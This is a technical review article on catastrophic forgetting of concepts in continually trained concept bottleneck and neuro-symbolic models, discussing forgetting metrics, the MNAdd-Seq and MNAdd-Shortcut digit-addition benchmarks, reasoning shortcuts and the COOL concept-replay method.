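# Catastrophic forgetting of concepts in continually trained concept bottleneck and neuro-symbolic models

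## Concept-based models, sequences of tasks and how forgetting is scored

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of artificial neural networks to lose what they have learned when they train on something new. Most research on it deals with ordinary classifiers, which predict a label such as "crow" directly from an image. Two other families of models first predict concepts, which are human-readable properties of the image such as "has black wings". A concept bottleneck model (CBM) then computes the label from the predicted concepts. A neuro-symbolic model, as the term is used here, derives the label from them by logical rules written in advance.

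Because these models predict labels from concepts, they can forget either one. A model that learns a series of tasks may start to get old labels wrong, which any ordinary test will catch. It may also keep getting the labels right but lose the concepts. For example, a unit that once responded to black wings may come to respond to something else. This loss is easy to miss because the labels are still correct, and it defeats the purpose of these models, since people choose them to read the concepts as reasons and to correct them when they are wrong.

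### From input to concepts to label

Researchers were already recognising faces and animals from named attributes in 2009, but neural networks that skipped the attributes soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea for modern networks. The model is a chain of two functions, f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into a list of numbers, one per concept, and f predicts the label from that list alone. In practice, g consists of a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a layer with exactly one unit per concept; f is the top layer. Training requires images annotated with both their true concepts and their labels, because an extra loss term pulls each unit towards its own concept. At test time the model needs only the image.

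Later research on forgetting also uses the bird dataset from that work, CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, covering features such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the individual annotations are noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged, whatever the particular photograph shows. The top layer is a single linear layer, so a species' score is a weighted sum of concept scores, and the weights show which attributes count for or against that species. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram of such weights for the tree swallow.

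A CBM's accuracy is measured separately for labels and concepts. On the birds, the best CBM got the species wrong 19.9% of the time and about 3% of individual concepts wrong. A comparable network without concepts got the species wrong 17.5% of the time. On knee x-rays, where the concepts are ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and the label is a grade of arthritis, using concepts did not increase the label error.

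Predicting the concepts first lets a person correct the model by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can overwrite that one concept, and the top layer recomputes the grade. This works because the label depends on the image only through the predicted concepts, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still gives as the reason for intervening. Koh and colleagues simulated such a radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with their true values from the data. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

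Correction only helps if the concepts mean what their names suggest, and training does not guarantee that. g and f can be trained separately, or together on a weighted sum of label loss and concept loss. Joint training gave the best species accuracy, but it also lets the label loss distort the concepts. When Koh and colleagues lowered the weight on the concept loss to 0.01 in the x-ray model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. That model was trained on a single task, so concepts can fail to match their names even without forgetting.

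### When the rules come with the model

A CBM learns its top layer from data. DeepProbLog, a programming language introduced by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), replaces that layer with logic. The programmer supplies rules, and neural networks supply probabilities for the facts that the rules mention. The standard exercise is digit addition. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits. The prior knowledge, K, is the single rule that the first digit plus the second equals the label. The network that recognises digits never receives a digit label, so it has to learn to recognise them from the sums alone.

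Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, write the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c u_K(y | c) · p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x) · … · p(c_k | x)

The sum runs over every possible combination c of concept values. The product on the right is the probability of that combination, because the model treats the concepts as independent given the image. The factor u_K(y | c) enforces K. It is zero if K forbids the label y together with c, and otherwise it is one divided by the number of labels that K allows with c. In digit addition, every pair of digits has exactly one sum, so the factor is always zero or one.

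Suppose the network gives the first image probability 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9, and gives the second probability 1 of being a 1. Only two of the hundred possible pairs then have nonzero probability: (4, 1) with 0.9 × 1 and (9, 1) with 0.1 × 1. K matches (4, 1) with the sum 5 and (9, 1) with the sum 10, so the model outputs 5 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1.

Suppose the second image is also uncertain, with probability 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 6. Two pairs of digits now sum to 10. The pair (9, 1) has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and (4, 6) has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the probability of 10 is 0.26. The sum 5 has probability 0.72 and the sum 15 has the remaining 0.02. Training raises the probability of the correct sum. If that sum is 10, training can do this by making either pair more probable, and the label doesn't show which pair is correct.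 This allows reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong assignments of meaning to concepts that still yield the right label on every training example.

The rule still makes learning easier. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares DeepProbLog with a plain network that receives both images at once. DeepProbLog learns faster and ends up more accurate because it only has to distinguish ten digits, while the plain network has to distinguish a hundred pairs of digits. Summing over all combinations takes more computation as the number of concepts grows, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a circuit that gives the same answer with less computation.

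Every forbidden combination has weight zero, so the predicted concepts and labels together never violate K. This property, called knowledge consistency, does not guarantee that the concepts match the images, so a model that swaps two digits can still add them correctly.

### Learning one task after another

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training data. When all of those data come from a new task, nothing protects the weights that the old task depended on. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), the first experiments on this problem, by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting after even a little new training. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage might be mild, since many small weight changes could largely cancel out. The same network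 learns both tasks well if their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) splits CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. A network trained on all ten classes at once classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. A network trained on the five tasks in turn, with no countermeasure against forgetting, classified 19.6% correctly. A network would score about the same if it classified the last two classes almost perfectly and got every image from the other eight wrong.

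The amount of forgetting measured depends on the test. In the *task-incremental* setting, the network is told at test time which task each image belongs to and only has to choose among that task's classes. The two networks scored 98.3% and 61.0% in this setting. In the *class-incremental* setting, the network isn't told the task. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that trains first on pianos and guitars, then on saxophones and violins. In the task-incremental test, it only has to tell a piano from a guitar or a saxophone from a violin, while in the class-incremental test it has to choose among all four. In a third setting, called *domain-incremental*, the classes stay the same but the look of the inputs changes, as when a car has to drive in new weather.

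Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, argue for testing without telling the model which task an example comes from, because knowing the task gives away part of the answer, or all of it when each task has only one class. Marconato and colleagues add that, for concepts, the task-incremental score does not account for accuracy on old concepts that have stopped appearing by the last task, which are the ones a model is likely to forget.

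### The standard remedies

Five remedies appear as baselines in work on concept models, and by the standards of the field most of them are history.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The paper compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the important weights.

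Learning without forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem published in 2017, stores no old examples. It records how the old network responds to the *new* task's images and penalises drift from those responses.

Experience replay (ER) keeps a small buffer of old examples with their labels and mixes them into later training. The idea goes back to the 1990s.

Buzzega and colleagues introduced dark experience replay (DER), which stores the network's raw output scores for each buffered example in place of the label. During later training, the network has to reproduce those scores, which carry more information than a label. For instance, they can show that a particular 2 looks rather like a 3.

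DER++ does the same and also trains on the true labels of the buffered examples. Its full loss is

loss on the new task + α · (squared distance between stored and current scores) + β · (label loss on buffered examples)

On the five CIFAR-10 tasks, without the hint and with room for 200 stored images, ER reached 44.8%, DER 61.9% and DER++ 64.9%. LwF and a later variant of EWC both stayed at about 19.5%, no better than doing nothing. However, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC markedly reduces forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, though it slightly impairs the learning of new tasks. The ten classes in those tests never change. Methods of this type do poorly when new classes keep arriving, a weakness that Javadi and colleagues still list in 2026. *Continual Learning without Continual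 Training* (2026) still uses DER++ as a baseline, with α and β both at 0.5, the values that Buzzega and colleagues had found to be stable.

All five remedies come from work on networks without concepts. When applied to a concept-based model in the standard way, DER stores the model's label scores in its buffer but not its predictions for each concept.

### The accuracy matrix

Measuring forgetting requires testing the model more than once. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task after it finishes training on each one, and collecting the results in a square matrix. The entry A(t, s) is the accuracy on the test set of task s after training on task t. Here is an invented example with three tasks, with accuracies in per cent.

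| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 80 | 15 | 10 |
| After task 2 | 84 | 90 | 20 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. Entries below the diagonal show accuracy on earlier tasks, and entries above it show accuracy on tasks the model has not yet learned.

*Final accuracy* is the average of the bottom row: (60 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 73.3. Papers report this score more than any other, but on its own it is a poor measure of forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model that completely forgot the first of two tasks (0% and 100%) has the same average as one that never learned the second (100% and 0%).

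In Chaudhry and colleagues' version, *average forgetting* is the mean drop from each old task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy. If task 1 peaked at 84% and ended at 60%, and task 2 fell from 90% to 70%, the drops are 24 and 20 points, and average forgetting is 22 points. The last task is excluded because the model has had no time to forget it.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define *backward transfer* as final accuracy minus accuracy just after learning, so it uses the diagonal instead of the peak and reverses the order of subtraction. That gives 60 − 80 = −20 for task 1 and 70 − 90 = −20 for task 2, an average of −20. The two measures differ by two points in magnitude because accuracy on task 1 rose from 80 to 84 while the model was learning task 2. Chaudhry and colleagues object that backward transfer hides such a rise and the fall after it. The objection seems fair, but old tasks seldom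 improve in class-incremental experiments, and when they don't, the two measures differ little except in sign.

*Forward transfer* uses the entries above the diagonal. It compares accuracy on each task just before the model trains on it with the accuracy of an untrained network. If the untrained network scores 10% on every task, the gains are 15 − 10 = 5 and 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points, for an average of 7.5. This measure tends to be uninformative for an ordinary classifier, which has little chance of naming a class it has never seen. It is more useful for a model with rules, because a model that can recognise a 4 and a 7 can get their sum, 11, right before it has trained on any example with that sum.

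With the definitions above, forgetting makes average forgetting *positive* and backward transfer *negative*, but several papers depart from these definitions. Backward transfer in the example is −20 by the definition above. Marconato and colleagues print a formula that reverses the subtraction and divides by the total number of tasks, which would give +13.3, yet their table of results shows forgetting as negative. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) averages the entries below the diagonal without subtracting the diagonal, which gives 71.3. Forward measures vary as well. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) uses that heading for the average of the diagonal, here 86.7, where Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would report 7.5. Comparing such figures across papers without checking the formulas can therefore be misleading.

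A model can also score low on forgetting because it learned little in the first place. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure *intransigence*, which is the accuracy on a new task of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus the accuracy of the model under test. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) finds that plain sequential training, with no protection for old tasks, does best on this measure. Methods that constrain the network to protect old tasks do worse.

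The same matrix can be used for concepts if each entry is the model's accuracy on the *concepts* in that test set, averaged over concepts. Every measure can then be computed in the same way. The average of the bottom row is final concept accuracy, and a fall down a column is concept forgetting. Accuracy can be misleading for yes-or-no attributes, because a bird lacks most of the 112 attributes and a model can score well by predicting "absent" nearly everywhere. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird concepts from a network trained on species alone. The error was only 9%, but the F1 score, which doesn't count correct "absent" predictions, was 0.77, against 0.92 for their CBMs.

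Most papers on continual learning fill in the matrix for labels only, usually because their networks have no concepts to score. Marconato and colleagues observe that existing strategies against forgetting also aim to preserve only label accuracy. Digit addition shows how much a label matrix can leave out. If every image in a test set shows a 4 and a 1, a model that has come to read every 4 as a 3 and every 1 as a 2 will still answer 5 each time. Its entry is 100% in the label matrix and zero in the concept matrix.

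## Adding digits when each task brings new sums

Digit addition becomes a continual-learning problem when a model is trained on a few sums at a time. Marconato and colleagues built such a sequence, MNAdd-Seq, from pairs of MNIST digits. It has nine tasks with two sums each, from 0 and 1 in the first task to 16 and 17 in the last. The addition rule stays the same, but the digits that appear vary between tasks because only certain pairs add up to each sum.

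| Task | Sums | Digits that appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 0–3 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 0–5 |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 0–7 |
| 5 | 8, 9 | 0–9 |
| 6 | 10, 11 | 1–9 |
| 7 | 12, 13 | 3–9 |
| 8 | 14, 15 | 5–9 |
| 9 | 16, 17 | 7–9 |

A 0 can't appear after task 5, because its largest possible sum is 0 + 9 = 9. The 1s and 2s stop after task 6, the 3s and 4s after task 7, and the 5s and 6s after task 8. The last task contains only 7s, 8s and 9s. The final test covers all eighteen sums.

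MNAdd-Seq is designed to have no reasoning shortcuts, meaning that a model that gets every training label right must also be reading the digits correctly. In task 3, for example, the sums are 4 and 5. Two 2s make 4, so a model that reads both images in the same way can only get this pair right by reading a 2 as 2. A 2 and a 3 make 5, so it must also read a 3 as 3. A 1 and a 3 make 4, so it must read a 1 as 1, and the remaining digits follow in the same way. The same argument applies to all nine tasks because each pairs an even sum with the next odd one.

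However, the chain only reaches digits that appear in the task. Nothing in task 9 depends on how the model reads a 2. A model that learned to read a 2 and later misreads it has forgotten it, since training never rewarded a wrong reading.

Marconato and colleagues trained two models on this sequence. The CBM received the true digits for 10% of its training examples and had to learn addition by itself. DeepProbLog received the addition rule but no digit labels. Methods with a replay buffer could keep 1,000 old examples, and each result is an average over ten runs with different random seeds. Training on all the data at once gives about 96% label accuracy and 99% concept accuracy, so the problem is easy when the data isn't split into a sequence. Concept accuracy is higher because it scores each digit separately, while one misread digit usually makes the sum wrong.

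### What remained after nine tasks

The table gives final accuracy in per cent. Fine-tuning means training on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. COOL, Marconato and colleagues' own method, is a form of concept replay.

| Model | Method | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Fine-tuning | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| CBM | LwF | 18.1 | 63.2 |
| CBM | DER | 18.6 | 53.1 |
| CBM | COOL | 38.0 | 78.1 |
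| DeepProbLog | Fine-tuning | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| DeepProbLog | DER | 68.3 | 81.3 |

A model that masters one task out of nine and fails the rest scores 11.1% on labels, so the fine-tuned CBM retained little beyond the last task. Its concept accuracy was higher, at 36.2%, but most of that may come from digits still in use. The digits 7, 8 and 9 make up about 31% of all digits in the nine test sets, so a model that recognised only those three would score about 31%.

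Fine-tuned DeepProbLog did even worse, scoring 6.9%. Even if all its correct answers were in the last task, it got no more than 62% of that task right. Answering 16 to every pair would score about as well. The addition rule was still in place, but it can't help when the network misreads the digits. DeepProbLog also had no digit labels to help keep that network accurate, while the CBM had some in every task.

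With LwF, the CBM still reads 63.2% of the digits correctly, about twice what it would score by knowing only the last three digits, even though most readers would take its label accuracy of about 18% as near-total forgetting. DER's label accuracy is half a point higher than LwF's, but its concept accuracy is ten points lower. Anyone choosing between the two methods by label accuracy would therefore pick the model that had lost more of its concepts.

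Some drop from digit accuracy to sum accuracy is unavoidable, since a sum needs two digits. If a model reads 63.2% of digits correctly, its errors are independent, and it can add, it should get about 0.632², or 40%, of the sums right. The LwF model got 18.1%. The same estimate gives 28% for the CBM with DER, which scored 18.6%, and 61% for the CBM with COOL, which scored 38.0%. For DeepProbLog with DER, the estimate is 66%, close to the model's score of 68.3%. The estimate is rough because errors cluster on digits that have left the training data. Still, DeepProbLog gets about as many sums right as its digit accuracy allows, and the CBM gets clearly fewer than its own allows.

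### How the top layer forgets addition

The missing sums suggest a problem in the CBM's top layer, whose learned weights connect each predicted digit to each possible sum. During task 9 the right answer is always 16 or 17, so each training step tends to raise the scores of those two sums and lower all the others. Even if the model still reads a 2 and a 3 correctly, it can get their sum wrong because the top layer no longer gives 5 the highest score after six tasks without an example of that answer.

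Ordinary classifiers have a similar weakness. *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget* (Banayeeanzade and Rostami, 2025) cites earlier findings that a network's final layers drift considerably during sequential training while its first layers stay much the same. In a CBM, the final layer turns concepts into labels, so it is among the parts most exposed to this drift.

DeepProbLog has no such weights. K assigns the pair (2, 3) the sum 5 with probability 1, and training does not change this.

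A fixed rule also changes what a model can learn from replay. Suppose the buffer holds a 2 and a 3 from task 3, and the model now answers 16. In a CBM, training can restore the answer 5 by changing the top layer, the network that recognizes the digits, or both, so the digit predictions may stay wrong. In DeepProbLog, the only way to get 5 is to change how the network classifies the images. DER stores only label scores, but it raises DeepProbLog's concept accuracy from 6.7% with fine-tuning to 81.3%, and the CBM's from 36.2% to 53.1%.

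The two models differ in supervision as well as in the top layer, so the comparison isn't clean. But the difference in supervision favours the CBM, which had true digit labels for a tenth of its examples and still ended up 28 points behind on concepts. The fixed rule is therefore the more likely explanation for the gap.

Label accuracy can therefore stay high while concepts go wrong, and in MNAdd-Seq it collapsed even though many concepts survived. These two failures need different repairs. A model that no longer recognises a 2 needs more training on images of 2s. If the LwF-trained CBM has mostly lost its ability to add, the estimate above suggests that applying the addition rule to its digit predictions should recover roughly 40% of the sums with no further training.

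### Using old digits in new sums

At the end of the sequence, DeepProbLog's label accuracies with DER and COOL are less than four points apart, but its forward transfer is 44.5 with DER and 83.2 with COOL. Forward transfer is higher when a model gets new sums right before it has trained on them.

In MNAdd-Seq, the model has seen all ten digits by the end of task 5, and tasks 6 to 9 only combine them into larger sums. A model that reads every digit correctly after task 5 can get sums of 16 and 17 right four tasks before it trains on them.

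The final test can't measure how well the model handles new sums, because by then it has trained on every sum. Suppose a model misreads 8s after task 5. It will fail on many of the new sums and then train on them, which corrects the 8s before the final test because no reasoning shortcut is available. DER's lower forward transfer suggests that it read digits less reliably during training and that new tasks partly corrected this. DER's score varied widely between the ten runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For a system that will meet new combinations of familiar concepts, forward transfer is probably the more useful score.

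### Consistent answers can still be wrong

DeepProbLog stays knowledge-consistent throughout the sequence because forgetting changes the network's weights but not the factor u_K. The fine-tuned model with 6.9% label accuracy is as consistent as the one with 68.3%. For example, if it misreads a 2 and a 3 as two 8s and answers 16, the answer is wrong but still follows the rule of addition.

Consistency is weaker when K enters only as a penalty in the loss. The network then predicts digits and label separately, and training penalizes disagreement between them. Marconato and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee consistency, because the network can still predict a 2, a 3 and the sum 9 at test time. Sequential training makes this worse because the penalty only applies to examples in the current training data. A model in task 9 can learn to make predictions consistent with addition for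 7s, 8s and 9s while its predictions for small digits become inconsistent.

Marconato and colleagues note that if K is built into the model and the rule changes between tasks, the old rules must be stored too. Suppose the first three tasks ask for the sum of two digits and the fourth asks for their product. The buffer holds images of a 2 and a 3 with the label 5. If the model applies the new rule to this example, only the digits 1 and 5 fit, so replay will teach the network to misread both images. With the old rule, the example still teaches the right digits. A rule takes up far less memory than a buffer of images, but somebody has to keep track of which rule belongs to which example.

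MNAdd-Seq avoids this problem by using one rule for all nine tasks. KANDY, a benchmark of images of geometric shapes described in *LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), uses a different logical rule in every task.

### When the rules themselves are learned in sequence

A model can forget a rule it has to learn, but not one a programmer writes into it. In *Continual Reasoning*, Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez (2023) taught logical rules to a network in stages and tracked how well it satisfied each one. They used Logic Tensor Networks, in which a small neural network stands for each property, such as "is a bird", and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each individual. Training raises the average truth of the rules, but nothing enforces them afterwards.

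A rule such as "all birds can fly" needs a single truth value for a whole group. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the formula

truth = 1 − ( (1/n) · Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

where u₁ to u_n are the truth values for the n individuals and p sets the strictness. If three birds score 1 and a fourth scores 0.2, the plain average (p = 1) is 0.8. With p = 2 the truth of the rule is 0.6, because the larger exponent gives more weight to the exception.

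The main experiment of Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez uses the classic puzzle that birds fly and penguins are birds, but penguins don't fly. In the most successful version, the first stage taught the network which animals are birds and which are penguins. The second taught that birds fly and other animals don't, and the third that penguins don't fly. During each later stage the network also practised a random selection of earlier rules, a form of replay that uses rules instead of images. The table shows how far the network satisfied each of four statements, in per cent.

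| Statement | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | All rules at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal birds are birds | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| Penguins are birds | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 61.8 |
| Normal birds can fly | 53.9 | 99.9 | 84.7 | 96.2 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 53.1 | 0.01 | 99.7 | 62.8 |

After stage 2 the network concludes that penguins fly, which is reasonable given what it has learned so far. Stage 3 corrects this, but the network partly forgets the rule "normal birds can fly", whose satisfaction drops from 99.9% to 84.7%. The drop is larger at first, because the network has no reason yet to treat other birds differently from penguins and starts to conclude that they can't fly either. Replaying the earlier rules then reverses most of this drop.

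The staged network handles penguins far better than the one that learned all the rules at once, so Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez argue that learning in the right order helps. That holds for this puzzle, which has a built-in contradiction, but the network mostly failed to learn an exception to the exception when they added one, a "super-penguin" that can fly.

Their second experiment supports the argument less well. It uses facts about who in a group smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom, along with general rules such as "smokers have cancer". Learning everything at once gave an overall satisfaction of 0.813, while the two staged versions ended at 0.780 and 0.732.

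The version that ended at 0.732 also shows that a rule's score can improve while a concept gets worse. The network learned the facts first, then the rules about friendship, then the rules about cancer. Satisfaction of the facts about who smokes fell from 0.999 to 0.811 to 0.653 across these stages. In the last stage, "smokers have cancer" reached 0.978 and "non-smokers don't have cancer" reached 0.991. Together, these two rules imply that smokers and cancer patients are the same people. Satisfaction of the facts about cancer stayed at 0.999, so the network seems to have satisfied the rules by changing its predictions of who smokes.

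Work that combines logical rules with continual learning is still scarce. Lorello and colleagues list MNAdd-Seq among the few existing benchmarks, which they criticize for being short and showing each group of classes only once. Their tool, LTLZinc, generates longer and less regular sequences. The user writes a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "plants will appear at least once", and the tool produces a series of image datasets that satisfies it. Classes can then disappear and come back, as they often would outside the laboratory. In MNAdd-Seq, the digit 0 disappears after task 5 and never returns, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how quickly a model would relearn it.

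### Keeping the symbolic part frozen

Banayeeanzade and Rostami try to avoid forgetting by never training the part of the system that recognises concepts. A symbolic learner handles all old tasks, and a neural learner handles only the newest one. Both are built on the same frozen image network.

The symbolic learner starts with a detector that turns an image into a graph. The nodes are objects, such as a red triangle, and the edges are spatial relations, such as "to the right of". Banayeeanzade and Rostami train this detector before the sequence begins and then freeze it. To learn a new class, the system converts all the class's training images to graphs and stores the graph most similar to the others. To classify an image from an old task, it finds the closest stored graph. The neural learner is an ordinary small network trained from scratch for each task. At test time the system requires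 the task identity of each image, because this determines which learner classifies it.

The tests used two collections of simple scenes, each with ten tasks of ten classes. On the drawn scenes, final label accuracy was 71.5% for the combined system and 67.2% for the symbolic learner alone. ER, the best of the purely neural methods, reached 35.0%, and a network trained on all tasks together reached 92.2%. The combined system includes a neural learner because the symbolic one is mediocre even on tasks it has just learned. Measured just after each task, the symbolic learner scored 67.2% on that task and the combined system scored 90.6%.

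The claim in the title depends on a proof that the symbolic learner has zero forgetting, and the proof assumes that the detector never changes. The result follows almost automatically from that assumption, since the same image always produces the same graph and the stored graphs stay as they were. Concept forgetting can't happen because concept learning ended before the first task. The comparison with the neural methods is also somewhat uneven, because the symbolic learner must be given the relevant kinds of objects and relations in advance.

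Banayeeanzade and Rostami use two measures, both averages of label accuracy. Neither scores the objects or relations that the detector finds, so the experiment doesn't measure concepts. Banayeeanzade and Rostami attribute the symbolic learner's errors to graphs that differ from the true ones, largely because the objects shift position from image to image. A concept score would have been useful even without forgetting, because it would show how often the graphs are wrong and whether the detector mistakes the objects or only their arrangement.

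Freezing works when all the concepts are available before the sequence starts, which isn't the case in MNAdd-Seq. The first task contains only 0s and 1s, so a network frozen at that point would never learn to recognize a 2. The 8 and the 9 don't appear until task 5, when the model has to learn them without forgetting the eight digits it already knows.

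## Adding digits when the first task allows wrong readings

MNAdd-Seq has no reasoning shortcuts, but Marconato and colleagues also built MNAdd-Shortcut, in which a model can get every training sum right while misreading half of the digits. It has only two tasks. Task 1 contains even digits in four combinations:

- 0 + 6 = 6
- 4 + 6 = 10
- 2 + 8 = 10
- 4 + 8 = 12

Task 2 contains odd digits in every combination. There are 11,000 examples for training, 2,800 for validation and 2,000 for the final test, which covers both tasks. Another 4,000 examples form a separate test of combinations that never occur in training, such as 0 + 1 and 8 + 8.

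The model is DeepProbLog with the addition rule built in. Its network reads each image separately, so its reading of a 4 can't depend on the digit next to it.

### Four equations and five unknowns

Suppose the network reads all images of the same digit alike. Write c₀ for its reading of a 0, c₂ for its reading of a 2, and so on. To get every label in task 1 right, the readings have to satisfy

c₀ + c₆ = 6
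c₄ + c₆ = 10
c₂ + c₈ = 10
c₄ + c₈ = 12

Four equations can't determine five unknowns. If s is the reading of a 6, then c₀ = 6 − s and c₄ = 10 − s. Putting c₄ into the last equation gives c₈ = 12 − (10 − s) = 2 + s, so c₂ = 10 − (2 + s) = 8 − s.

Every reading must also be a digit from 0 to 9. Since 6 − s can't be negative and 10 − s can't exceed 9, s must be from 1 to 6, which leaves six possibilities.

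| s | 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The bottom row is the correct reading and the other five are reasoning shortcuts. Every shortcut gives the wrong value for all five even digits. The readings of 0, 2 and 4 are too high by 6 − s, and the readings of 6 and 8 are too low by the same amount. Each training pair takes one digit from {0, 2, 4} and one from {6, 8}, so the errors cancel in the sum.

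A single pair from within one group would have prevented this. For example, 8 + 8 = 16 requires 2 · (2 + s) = 16, which only s = 6 satisfies. Task 2 pairs every odd digit with itself, which fixes the digit's reading just as 2 + 2 = 4 does in MNAdd-Seq, so only the even digits are ambiguous.

Models often end up in the top row. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between a handwritten 4 and a 9. Once the network reads 4s as 9s, it can satisfy the equations only by reading 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. All five readings are odd, and task 2 trains the network to give only odd digits as answers, which probably makes these readings more likely.

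Training on both tasks at once without concept labels often leads to the same shortcut, so the ambiguity comes from the data and the rule rather than from the sequence of tasks. The sequence adds the risk that a model with the right reading after task 1 will lose it during task 2.

### Why the labels can't settle the reading

Marconato and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their Theorem 1. A model maximizes the likelihood of its training data exactly when, for every example, it puts all of its concept probability on combinations that K allows for the given label.

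In digit addition, the probability of the correct label is the total probability of the digit pairs with that sum. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when all other pairs have zero probability. How the model divides the probability among the pairs with the correct sum doesn't change the total.

For images of a 4 and a 6, a network that is certain of (4, 6) and one that is certain of (9, 1) both assign probability 1 to the sum 10, so both have a loss of −log 1 = 0. Further training on these images would therefore not correct the second network, and neither would training on more images of the same four sums.

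Replay doesn't rule out the wrong reading either, because a buffered image of a 4 and a 6 with the label 10 fits it as well as the right one. The label scores that DER stores are also identical for the two readings. During task 2 the network can therefore start reading every 4 as a 9, as long as its readings of the other even digits change too. Marconato and colleagues describe DeepProbLog learning good concepts in one task and quickly losing them this way in the next, with high accuracy on both new and replayed examples.

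Because six readings are possible, it would be better for the model to show some uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, a 2026 paper, uses the term *confusion set* for the concept combinations that a model can exchange without changing the output. The paper's ideal is a model that spreads its probability evenly over that set. For a 4 and a 6, the six readings in the table give (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4), (7, 3), (8, 2) and (9, 1). A model that gave each pair a probability of 1/6 would still be certain that the sum is 10.

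DeepProbLog can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it treats the two digits as independent. Suppose it gives equal probability to reading the 4 as any digit from 4 to 9 and the 6 as any digit from 1 to 6. Only six of the 36 equally likely pairs add up to 10, so the probability of the correct label drops from 1 to 1/6 and the loss rises from 0 to log 6, about 1.79. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single reading of each digit, although nothing in the data favours the correct one.

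### How COOL protects concepts

Marconato and colleagues designed COOL (concept-level continual learning) to help a model learn the right concepts early and keep them during later tasks. The method has three steps.

1. Some training examples come with their true concepts. For these, training adds a cross-entropy loss on the concepts, which is low when the network gives the true digit a high probability.
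2. The buffer stores each selected image with its label and with the concept probabilities that the model assigned before the new task.
3. While training on the new task, the model also trains on examples from the buffer, using an additional loss.

The additional loss for each buffered example is

α · KL(current concept probabilities ‖ stored concept probabilities) − β · log(current probability of the stored label)

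The weights α and β set the importance of the two parts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For current probabilities p and stored probabilities q, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c) · log(p(c) / q(c))

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose that, after task 1, the model is given images of a 4 and a 6 to add. It assigns the first image a probability of 0.95 of being a 4 and 0.05 of being a 9, and the second 0.95 of being a 6 and 0.05 of being a 1. Both (4, 6) and (9, 1) add up to 10, so the probability of the correct sum is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the label loss is 0.10.

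If task 2 reverses these probabilities, the model becomes 95% sure of a 9 and a 1. The probability of 10 is still 0.905 and the label loss is still 0.10, so ordinary replay does not push the model to undo the change. But the KL term rises from zero to 2.65 for each digit, or 5.3 for the pair. To reduce it, the network has to go back to reading a 4 and a 6.

Marconato and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a reason to expect that stable concepts also protect old labels. After t tasks, the average loss over all of them is at most

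(1/t) · (loss on the current task) + ((t − 1)/t) · (the previous model's loss on the old tasks + γ · change in concept probabilities)

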